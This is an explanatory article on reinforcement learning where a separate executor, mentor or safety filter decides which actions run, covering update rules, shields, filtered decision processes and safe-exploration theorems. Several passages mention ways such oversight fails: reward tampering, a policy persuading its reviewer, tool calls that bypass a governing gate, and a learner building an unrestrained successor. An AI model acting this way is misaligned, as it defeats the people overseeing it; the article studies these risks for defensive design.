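# Reinforcement learning where a separate party decides which actions are carried out

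## The parts of the system and what passes between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts so that high scores become more common. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that write code have all learned partly in this way. Usually one system chooses an action, carries it out and learns from what follows. Designers can also have one party train the system while another decides which of its choices take effect, as when a self-driving car learns with a human ready to take the wheel.

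### Reward, policy and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the example of a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The cell the system is in is the *state*, a move up or down is an *action*, and the rule that picks a move in each cell is the *policy*. A policy may be fixed (always go down) or give probabilities (go down nine times in ten).

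Rewards that come sooner usually count for more. Murphy's example has a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Going down is therefore worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle cell, where the reward is one step further off, and 0.81 from the top cell. These numbers are action values. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

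The formal model behind such examples is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines it by five items: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. The standard model also assumes, usually without comment, that the action the policy picks is carried out.

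### Two update rules

Nobody hands the system its action values in advance. The training process has to estimate them from experience, which arrives as a series of records (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning is one rule for turning a record into a better estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state) and the old one. The step size η sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate. In Murphy's worked example, all values start at 0 and η is 1. The first trip ends with a move out of the bottom exit, so the value of going down from the bottom cell becomes 1. On the second trip, the value for the middle cell becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the third, the value for the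 top cell becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Sarsa differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action the system takes next, whether or not it is the best one. The name SARSA stands for the record the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action.

The third trip in Murphy's run shows the effect of the change. The system steps down from the middle cell to the bottom one and then steps back up. Under Q-learning, the value of going down from the middle stays at 0.9, because the update uses the best action at the bottom, which is worth 1, regardless of the step back up. Sarsa would use the value of the step back up, which is still 0, and cut the estimate for going down from 0.9 to 0. The drop is this large because the step size is 1. With a small step size, the estimate would settle near an average over the moves that actually follow, including detours.

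A learning system sometimes departs from the best-looking action on purpose, because it cannot find out what an action is worth without trying it. A common scheme, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the effect with a walk beside a cliff, where the shortest route runs along the edge and a random step can cause a fall. Q-learning learns the edge route because it values each step as if no random steps came after it, so the walker keeps falling from time to time while it explores. Sarsa learns a path further from the edge because its estimates include the falls.

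Sarsa is an *on-policy* rule, which means it estimates the value of the current policy from actions that policy chose. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn about one policy from actions that another rule chose. The rule that generated the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*. Murphy notes that the records for Q-learning may come from older versions of the policy or from the logs of an existing system that does not learn.

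This freedom has limits. When the estimates fit in a table, Q-learning reaches the correct values if every action is carried out infinitely often in every state and the step size shrinks suitably. A party that always blocks an action breaks the first condition for that action. Large systems also replace the table with an approximation, such as a neural network, and the guarantee no longer holds. Murphy describes a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere. The behaviour policy picks one action six times in seven, while the policy under evaluation always picks the other. On this data, a standard method that updates estimates from other estimates produces values that grow without bound. The same method converges on data from the policy under evaluation.

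Policy-gradient methods, which are common in training language models, change the probability of each action directly rather than through Q, raising or lowering it according to the reward that followed.

### Once round the loop

Textbooks use "agent" for everything on the learner's side, which becomes awkward once the roles separate. *think carefully before calling rl policies agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the word because it assumes that training has produced something agentic, whereas "policy" is standard and neutral.

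The *policy* is the rule under training. The *trainer* is the process that updates the policy from records and rewards, together with the people who run it. The *executor* is the separate party (a person, a program or an institution) that decides what reaches the environment. Each step has a *proposed action*, which the policy chose, and an *executed action*, which took effect. An *override* occurs when the executor blocks or replaces the proposed action. Splitting a program across several machines is not by itself a safety measure, because safety depends on who has authority over execution.

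The loop starts when the policy observes the state and proposes an action. The designer has to decide who may refuse the action and what information they receive. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts a "protocol program" between the learner and the environment, and every action, state and reward must pass through it. A human adviser can receive the history and the proposed action, then return that action or a different one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for software agents, based on the steps completed so far and the intended next step. It requires the check to be deterministic, because otherwise the same history could get different verdicts and nobody could verify the log. Abel and colleagues allow for a human whose answers vary. A fixed rule is easier to audit, but a person can handle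 cases that no rule covers.

A check must happen before an action is carried out to prevent a violation, because a later check can only record it. The check must also cover every action. *Pollard* (2026), a software library that controls and logs the steps of AI agents, can enforce its refusals only if each governed action passes through its gate before running. According to its documentation, this can fail if a program calls the tool without going through the library or if the rules cannot classify the action.

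The environment then responds to the actions the executor allows. In a simulator, the executor can inspect an action's result before deciding whether to allow it. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for AI agents, first tests whether an action is well formed, compatible and within the available resources. It then checks current conditions, computes a candidate result, and examines that result before committing it or rolling it back. In a real laboratory, the executor has to decide before the action is carried out, because effects such as spills cannot be rolled back.

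The MDP takes the reward as given, but in a working system a person or piece of code must compute it from the response. In Murphy's general diagram, the learner does this itself by comparing its own state with its goal. In the scheme of Abel and colleagues, the human can change the reward before it reaches the learner. Yang, Shi and Shen, in *Teaching Reinforcement Learning Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, study a principal who sees the whole system but cannot act on it, and who steers the acting agent only by adjusting its rewards. An executor who only blocks actions is in the opposite position, with authority over execution but not over rewards. Where the reward is computed also matters because an action that can reach the calculation can raise the score without doing the task, which is a form of *tampering*.

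When an action is overridden, the record of that step can contain either the action the learner proposed or the one that replaced it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid with a goal worth +1, lava pits worth −200 and plain cells worth 0. The learner stands beside a pit and proposes to step into it. The human sends nothing to the real environment, and gives the learner its old cell as the "next state" with a reward of −200 or lower. The record now describes a disastrous move that never took place, and the learner cannot tell whether the human or the environment produced this result. An executor could instead log the substituted action and the reward it earned. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods with formal safety guarantees, covers both practices and the option of keeping both records.

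Records are much larger when the policy is a language model that works with files and software. The training system for *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a model for such work, stores the input and output tokens (word fragments), their log-probabilities, the state of the workspace and services, and the evidence behind the grade. The stored probabilities let a trainer measure how far the policy has changed since it produced the data. If the tokens do not match or the workspace has drifted, the system quarantines the episode instead of counting it as an outcome of the policy. Otherwise, a record-keeping fault could teach the policy that a sound action had failed.

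Finally, the trainer updates the policy, and the new version begins proposing actions. An executor complicates the choice of learning rule. Langlois and Everitt distinguish the *virtual policy*, which is being trained, from the *empirical policy*, which describes the actions the environment receives. The two differ when the executor overrides the policy. Even fresh data from the newest policy is then partly off-policy, because the behaviour policy is the policy and the executor combined. The a′ in Sarsa's update also becomes ambiguous, since it could be the next action the policy proposed or the next one the executor carried out.

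### Three degrees of separation

In the mildest form of separation, the executor filters proposals one by one. A *safety filter*, for example, is an automatic executor that lets safe proposals through and replaces the others. Most of the actions carried out still come from the policy, so the trainer sees the results of the policy's proposals, except those the executor stopped. The protection depends on how well the executor judges each proposal, because any dangerous action it lets through takes effect in the world.

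With a wider separation, the trainer has only records of what another party did, such as the logs of a factory controller that engineers wrote by hand. The policy proposes no actions during training, so it cannot affect the environment. However, the trainer cannot find out what would have happened after an action that the other party never took. The protection also ends once the policy is put to use. Its actions then need approval, which may well come from a filter.

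In the extreme case, the executor carries out none of the policy's outputs, but the trainer rewards them anyway. For example, a program may withhold answers from every reader and score them later. The policy still produces its own outputs, unlike a policy trained on another party's logs. If the withholding is complete, the reward cannot depend on what the outputs caused people to do.

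## The safety argument: some mistakes cannot be learned from

Keeping some of the policy's actions out of the world costs the trainer information, so the practice needs a justification. The main one is an argument about safety with three premises:

1. A system that learns by trial must try actions whose effects it does not yet know.
2. Some effects are irreversible.
3. A party that training has not optimised for the reward is better placed than the policy to refuse such actions.

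If all three hold, somebody other than the policy should have the last word on untried actions.

### Two levers

In a simple example, a learner faces two identical levers. One gives a reward of 1 each time the learner pulls it. The other gives no reward and shuts the machine down permanently, so every later reward is 0. A coin toss decided which lever is which before the learner arrived, and the learner has no mark or earlier experience to tell them apart. If it pulls neither lever, it gets no reward.

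Suppose the learner pulls the left lever first with probability p. Its first pull is on the bad lever with probability p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½, whatever p is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good lever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so no learner can expect more than 5. A bad pull reveals which lever was which, but too late for the learner to use the information. A better update rule would not help, because the learner has no data before its first pull.

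Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses nearly the same pair of environments, which differ from each other only in that the two actions are swapped. Kosoy measures performance by *regret*, the gap between the learner's expected total reward and that of the best policy for the same environment. When every mistake is recoverable, a good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Kosoy defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Every algorithm has regret that grows this fast in at least one of the two environments.

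An adviser who knows which lever is good removes the loss. The learner asks once, the adviser pulls the good lever, and the learner repeats that pull and collects the full 10. If the adviser picks the good lever with probability q, the expected total is 10q, so an adviser who guesses does no better than the learner would alone.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise holds for a learner that gets information only from its own trials. The premise is weaker when the learner can use a simulator, a demonstration or another controller's logs to find out what an action does before trying it.

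A learner can also stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever, which has a prior probability of one half. At the first step, trying the second action is worthwhile because its expected value is 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe action, on a scale where 1 means full reward at every step. If a trial at step 100 fails, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and the expected loss from another trial exceeds the expected gain. The learner then stays with the safe action, even if the other would have begun to give a reward one step later. The premise therefore applies in full only to learners that must eventually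 find the best policy.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes the second premise by assuming either that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that the environment resets after each episode. Games and simulators fit these assumptions, but many physical tasks do not. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Engineers could confine all training to a laboratory where every error is recoverable, but Plaut and colleagues make the modest prediction that a sufficiently general system will still meet new situations after its release.

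In some settings, an executor can estimate whether an action is reversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which deals with learning without resets, describes a filter that predicts the discounted probability of returning to the starting states after an action. The task policy acts only while this estimate stays above a threshold. The estimate relies on an oracle to label the states the agent cannot return from, so some of the knowledge still comes from outside the learner.

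The third premise combines a claim about motive with a claim about knowledge, and the claim about motive is stronger. Designers rarely write a reward that captures everything they want. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) compares a strict reward maximiser to a genie that takes wishes literally. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including actions that score well only because of an error in the reward. An executor whose decisions do not depend on the score lacks that bias.

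The separate party may still be ignorant, like the adviser who guesses. Kosoy expects better, arguing that for any task a person can do, somebody already knows how to avoid the traps. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy favours putting a person in the loop over a formal specification. This reasoning does not apply to tasks that no person can do.

### Why thorough exploration ends in disaster

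Most learners, unlike the one in the lever room, can gather plenty of experience before they meet anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues show that this experience does not protect a learner that must eventually do as well as possible. They study *asymptotically optimal* learners. In every computable environment, the value of such a learner's policy approaches the best value available from the learner's current situation. This standard is lenient. A learner stuck in a trap meets it, because nothing better is available there.

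The first step is a lemma that if a recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up, such a learner must follow every computable course of action lasting m steps from it infinitely often. Suppose the learner stopped following one of these courses after n tries. Some computable environment matches the real one up to that point but grants maximal reward forever after try n + 1. A learner that never makes this try falls far short of the optimum in that environment, which contradicts the definition.

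Second, if a course of action destroys the learner with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 1%, that limit is 37% after 100 tries and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The learner therefore either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They count the second outcome as incapacitation for an advanced system in the real world, because it implies a huge loss of ordinary abilities.

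The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, because a learner that found one could stop exploring. The same result holds for the three best-known asymptotically optimal designs even without this assumption. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never learned whether he was missing a great opportunity.

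The theorem concerns infinite time, so it cannot be used to predict when the disaster will happen. It also covers only learners that succeed in every computable environment, which is far more than any practical system achieves. Within that scope, it rules out any exploration schedule that is both safe and certain to find the optimum. A safe learner therefore needs a weaker goal, and theorists have mostly chosen doing as well as a trusted mentor.

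### Handing over to a mentor

In the results that follow, the learner's own program contains a rule for when to hand over to the mentor (Kosoy's "adviser"), and the mentor then chooses the action for that step. The mentor is the executor on those steps but does not review proposals, so the policy acts unchecked on the others.

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour in it. At regular intervals it samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If the check fails, the adviser acts instead. In the lever room, the list has two hypotheses, and neither lever passes the check at first. The adviser pulls one, which eliminates one hypothesis, and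 the learner never needs the adviser again.

Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that, in every state, it has at least some small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre, and where no action is dangerous, it can even act at random. Kosoy still measures regret against the optimal policy, so the learner can end up performing much better than its adviser.

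The regret, as a share of the maximum possible reward, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^¼, where γ is the discount factor. The bound on the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^−¼. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the learner looks ahead, increasing that number from 100 to a million divides the regret bound by ten and multiplies the delegation bound by ten. But the constants grow faster than the number of hypotheses, and the proof applies only to finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

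Cohen and colleagues drop that restriction with a learner called Mentee, which works in any computable environment. It explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when the mentor's actions are expected to be more informative. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and in the limit Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor. They tested an approximation on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that subtract 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, and it handed over on about 7% of steps.

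Mentee explores safely, but a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap when it pursues reward on its own. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with a learner that plans for the worst. The learner takes its models of the world in order of probability, most probable first, until they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It hands control to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

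The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program could detect within set limits of time and memory. One possible model agrees with the real world until E occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. Until E occurs, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, so every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The learner then either does something else or hands over.

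The probability that the learner is never the first to cause E is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior probability the learner gave to the true environment and c is a positive constant that depends on E. If cw is 0.001, the risk is at most 1% when β is 0.99999, but when β is 0.99 the bound is negative and so gives no guarantee.

The theorem applies even if the designers have not described the catastrophe or thought of it. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy is among the countably many that the learner considers possible. The protection depends on the mentor not causing E, which the theorem does not guarantee. The true environment must also be among the learner's models, and the method is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models.

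### What later work adds

Kosoy's learner can in principle meet every state, but a real system hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it must judge which new situations resemble old ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that this is impossible in general. The paper treats each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. In the worst case, a learner that consults its mentor on an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into more independent sections than the learner can ask about, so the learner has to guess in most of them.

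Under two assumptions, however, the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of questions both fall to zero as the number of rounds grows. The mentor's policy must come from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones.

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this to learners that must also earn reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. The learner asks for help when its current state is too far from every state in which the mentor has demonstrated the action it intends to take. They measure regret by comparing the learner's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path, so regret includes all the reward the learner loses by falling into a trap.

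The method requires many questions. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving constants aside, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 534,000 when n is 10. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has.

Ebtekar and Cohen return to general environments with a simpler form of pessimism. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the learner therefore believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer with time. Its regret against the best of its mentors grows more slowly than time, whereas Cohen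 and Hutter showed only that their learner eventually catches up.

The policy never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the L required. The bound on how often the learner hands over for safety grows in step with L, so protection against more complicated events may require far more supervision. The ideal version of this learner is also not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments must show whether a workable setting of L exists.

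### Objections

The theorems do not rule out a learner tied to a mentor getting more reward than the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½. However pessimistic the learner is, in the long run it picks the better action more than half the time.

The ceiling applies to new kinds of outcome. Ebtekar and Cohen's learner does not distinguish good new outcomes from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve a result that requires superhuman performance. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can establish that these mentors are safe.

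A common, looser alternative trains the policy to maximise reward but penalises it for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the policy can exploit unusual possibilities that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator and a policy that may refuse to act, but this may leave a lasting need for human oversight.

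The executor may also be unable to judge what the policy proposes. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor need only know one safe action, whereas a person who blocks bad proposals must recognise every catastrophic one. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is better when the overseer can spot the danger, because it interferes least with a successful learner. But they argue that in complex environments, people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because such sequences would never occur to them, and might not recognise one if they saw it.

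This reply works only if the mentor can do the task safely from whatever situation the policy has created. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

Risk can also build up over steps that each look acceptable. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 5,000 steps is less than 1%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total added risk to approach zero, whereas a standard regret bound would limit only the average per step.

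The theorems about unprecedented events also offer some protection, because they define an event over the whole history. "The total leak has passed ten litres" is such an event, even if no single drip is alarming. But a policy that never crosses the threshold itself can still bring the total right up to it, and the mentor who then takes over may cross it. An executor who judges each proposal without a record of the earlier ones lacks even this protection.

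Finally, a reviewer has to read the policy's proposal, and a well-written plan may persuade them to approve it when they shouldn't. Handing over avoids this kind of influence, since the learner only asks the mentor to act and doesn't argue for any action. But the proofs assume the mentor is a fixed rule that nothing can corrupt, which is not true of people. The policy's earlier actions may also limit what a mentor can do. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a learner that has built a successor without the same restraints. The mentor can take over from the original learner and still be unable to stop the successor.

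## Executors built from rules and models of the environment

When the executor is a program, someone must specify in advance how it recognises unsafe proposals. This usually requires a rule that defines failure and a model that predicts the outcome of each action.

### Looking beyond the next state

Suppose a vehicle is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 8 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², and the executor reviews one proposal per second. The policy proposes to coast.

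A filter that checks only the next state for a collision can allow an action that makes a crash unavoidable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the distance a vehicle needs to stop as v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its maximum braking. If a vehicle moving at 8 m/s would be 2 m from a wall after coasting for a second, the filter would let it coast. With maximum braking of 5 m/s², it would then need 64/10 = 6.4 m to stop.

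The filter therefore has to check that the vehicle could still stop after the action, so its stopping distance, v²/10, must not exceed its distance to the wall. The states that meet this condition form a *controlled-invariant set*, meaning that from each state, at least one action is certain to keep the vehicle in the set. Ω* is the largest such set that contains no failures. At 10 m from the wall, it includes speeds up to 10 m/s.

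*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fixed policy can guarantee avoiding failure from a state outside Ω*. If one could, the states it might pass through would form a controlled-invariant set. Adding them to Ω* would produce a larger controlled-invariant set, which is impossible because Ω* is already the largest.

For the vehicle, the set follows from a formula. The standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, as Oh and colleagues note, so designers of more complicated systems rely on approximations. Some filters use a smaller set that engineers computed in advance. Others search at each step for a sequence of actions that ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the check to reject a safe action but never to pass an unsafe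 one.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposed action for one from another source, such as a backup controller or a random draw from the safe actions. For example, a vehicle moving at 8 m/s has 10 m in which to stop, and its backup controller brakes at the maximum of 5 m/s². In the next second, the vehicle covers 8 − 5/2 = 5.5 m and slows to 3 m/s. It then has 4.5 m left and needs 0.9 m to stop.

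*Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. Coasting means braking at 0, so the filter looks for the smallest braking b that keeps the vehicle in Ω*. After one second, the speed is 8 − b and the distance left is 10 − (8 − b/2) = 2 + b/2. The vehicle can still stop if

(8 − b)²/10 ≤ 2 + b/2

which rearranges to b² − 21b + 44 ≤ 0. The smallest solution is b = (21 − √265)/2, or about 2.4 m/s². Braking at 2.4 leaves the vehicle 3.2 m from the wall at 5.6 m/s, and it needs 3.1 m to stop. In the following second, nothing gentler than 4.9 m/s² is safe. Projection stays closer to what the policy wanted, but it uses up almost all the room for later choices.

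*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose coasting is unsafe, and the policy would coast with probability 0.7, brake at 3 m/s² with probability 0.2 and brake at 5 m/s² with probability 0.1. The mask removes coasting and rescales the other two probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3.

Masking is harder when actions are continuous. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* maps the policy's whole range of actions onto a safe range, but its formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. The vehicle's brakes work from 0 to 5, with a centre of 2.5, so the usable part of the safe range shrinks to roughly 2.4 to 2.6, which would rule out full braking. Masking also requires much of the set of safe actions at every step, whereas replacement requires only one safe action. If working out the set takes too long, a backup controller may be the only option.

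The choice of method also affects which actions appear in the training data. Projection concentrates experience at the edge of the safe set, because it moves every unsafe proposal there. A fixed backup makes its own action more common in the data, and random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found no safety violations with any of the three methods. Replacement, the easiest to build, performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

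The *Simplex* architecture, an established design in control engineering, is built around switching to a backup controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects between them. The safe controller can be crude because it only has to prevent disaster. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

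In the traditional version, the safe controller stays in charge once it has taken over, so the vehicle stops and the task remains unfinished. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead returns control to the high-performance controller when the system is safe and stable again. Phan and colleagues propose two tests for when to return control. One simulates the high-performance controller for a number of steps and returns control only if none of its actions would trigger another takeover. The other waits until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Both are stricter than the condition for taking over, to prevent rapid switching. While the safe controller is in charge, the trainer can keep improving the high-performance controller by simulating the effects its proposed actions would have had.

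### Shields before and after the policy's choice

A *shield* is a filter that a program generates from a formal statement of what must never happen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write such statements in temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions like "at every step" and "at the next step".

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. This limit follows from the rule and the model, so nobody had to specify it.

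To find such limits, the program treats the problem as a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks any outcome the model allows. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The program computes the states from which the system can avoid failure forever, and the shield allows exactly those actions certain to lead to another such state. These states correspond to Ω*, but for a simplified model of the environment. The shield interferes as little as the model permits, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation that no later action could prevent.

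A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, so it is a form of masking and only works with a learning algorithm that can accept a changing list of actions. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. It can protect a policy that has already finished training, and the learner needs no information about the shield.

The policy can also submit several actions in order of preference, and a post-posed shield carries out the first safe one. This follows the policy's ranking more closely than substituting a fixed action. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the only learner to find the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected them. Learners that proposed one action at a time found worse routes.

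Shielding did not slow learning in these experiments. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank task, Q-learning and Sarsa both found the best policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning rule that converges in such processes also converges with a shield. This holds only if the learner observes the shield's internal state and the way the shield chooses substitute actions stays fixed.

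### The filtered decision process

Convergence alone does not show how good the final policy is. Researchers have often assumed that a filter limits the policy's performance, since the policy cannot explore freely and may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Studies of control systems report a related problem, in which a controller repeatedly proposes unsafe actions and the system oscillates at the edge of the safe set.

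Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter costs nothing in the long run. They require the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be exactly zero. In each state s of Ω*, the safe actions are those that are certain to lead to another state in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ turns each proposal a into an executed action φ(s, a), with two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

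In the braking example, a filter that replaces unsafe proposals with full braking and one that projects them can both be perfect, because the definition restricts when the filter intervenes but not which safe action it substitutes.

The *filtered MDP* is the decision process that the policy faces when the filter counts as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω*. The probability of moving to s′ after proposing a is P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)), and the reward is R(s, φ(s, a)). Proposing to coast towards the wall thus has the effects and reward of braking. The theorem makes three claims about this process:

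1. Every state visited during training lies in Ω*, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy is within ε of the best possible value in the filtered MDP, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never risks failure in the original environment.

The safety claim follows by induction, because training starts in Ω* and each executed action leads to another state in Ω*. The filtered MDP has fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply with P and R replaced by their filtered versions. The proofs' other conditions must still hold, including enough exploration. For Q-learning, this means trying every *proposal* often enough. A blocked proposal has the same value as the action that replaces it, so the filter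 leaves no gaps in the Q-table.

The argument for optimality compares two maximisations. In the filtered MDP, the best value in a state is the maximum over all proposals a of

R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. In the original problem, the maximum runs over safe actions only. But as a ranges over all proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions: it never produces an unsafe one, and it leaves each safe one unchanged. The two maxima are therefore equal. Since the discount factor is below 1, each equation has a single solution, so the optimal values are equal too. A policy in the filtered MDP also earns exactly what the policy and filter earn together in the original environment.

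The theorem's comparison includes only policies that never risk failure, so a policy that accepts a small risk of a crash might get more reward. The theorem also covers only the final result of learning, not its speed.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A two-wheeled car had to either reach a goal without touching pillars or a wall, or circle quickly inside a square wall. Before training the car on these tasks, they trained a fallback policy to avoid failure and an estimate of how safe each state is. One filter relied on this estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and allowed the action if the car could come to a near stop.

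Over five runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), which ended an episode at each violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and higher returns than any other method, probably because unfiltered learners waste many trials crashing when they circle fast near a wall.

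These results support the theorem but don't test it directly, because neither filter was perfect in the formal sense. The violation counts also exclude the two million simulator steps used to train the fallback policy.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem applies only if the filter is as permissive as safety allows. If the designers double the required stopping distance as a precaution, the speed limit at 10 m from the wall drops from 10 m/s to about 7.1 m/s. The vehicle is still safe, but the best policy the filter allows may be slower than the best safe policy. A filter that passes unsafe actions loses the safety guarantee as well, as happened with the learned estimate.

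Training must also start inside Ω*. A vehicle that begins 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s needs 14.4 m to stop, so no action is safe. The filter can still choose the least bad action, but the theorem does not cover the result.

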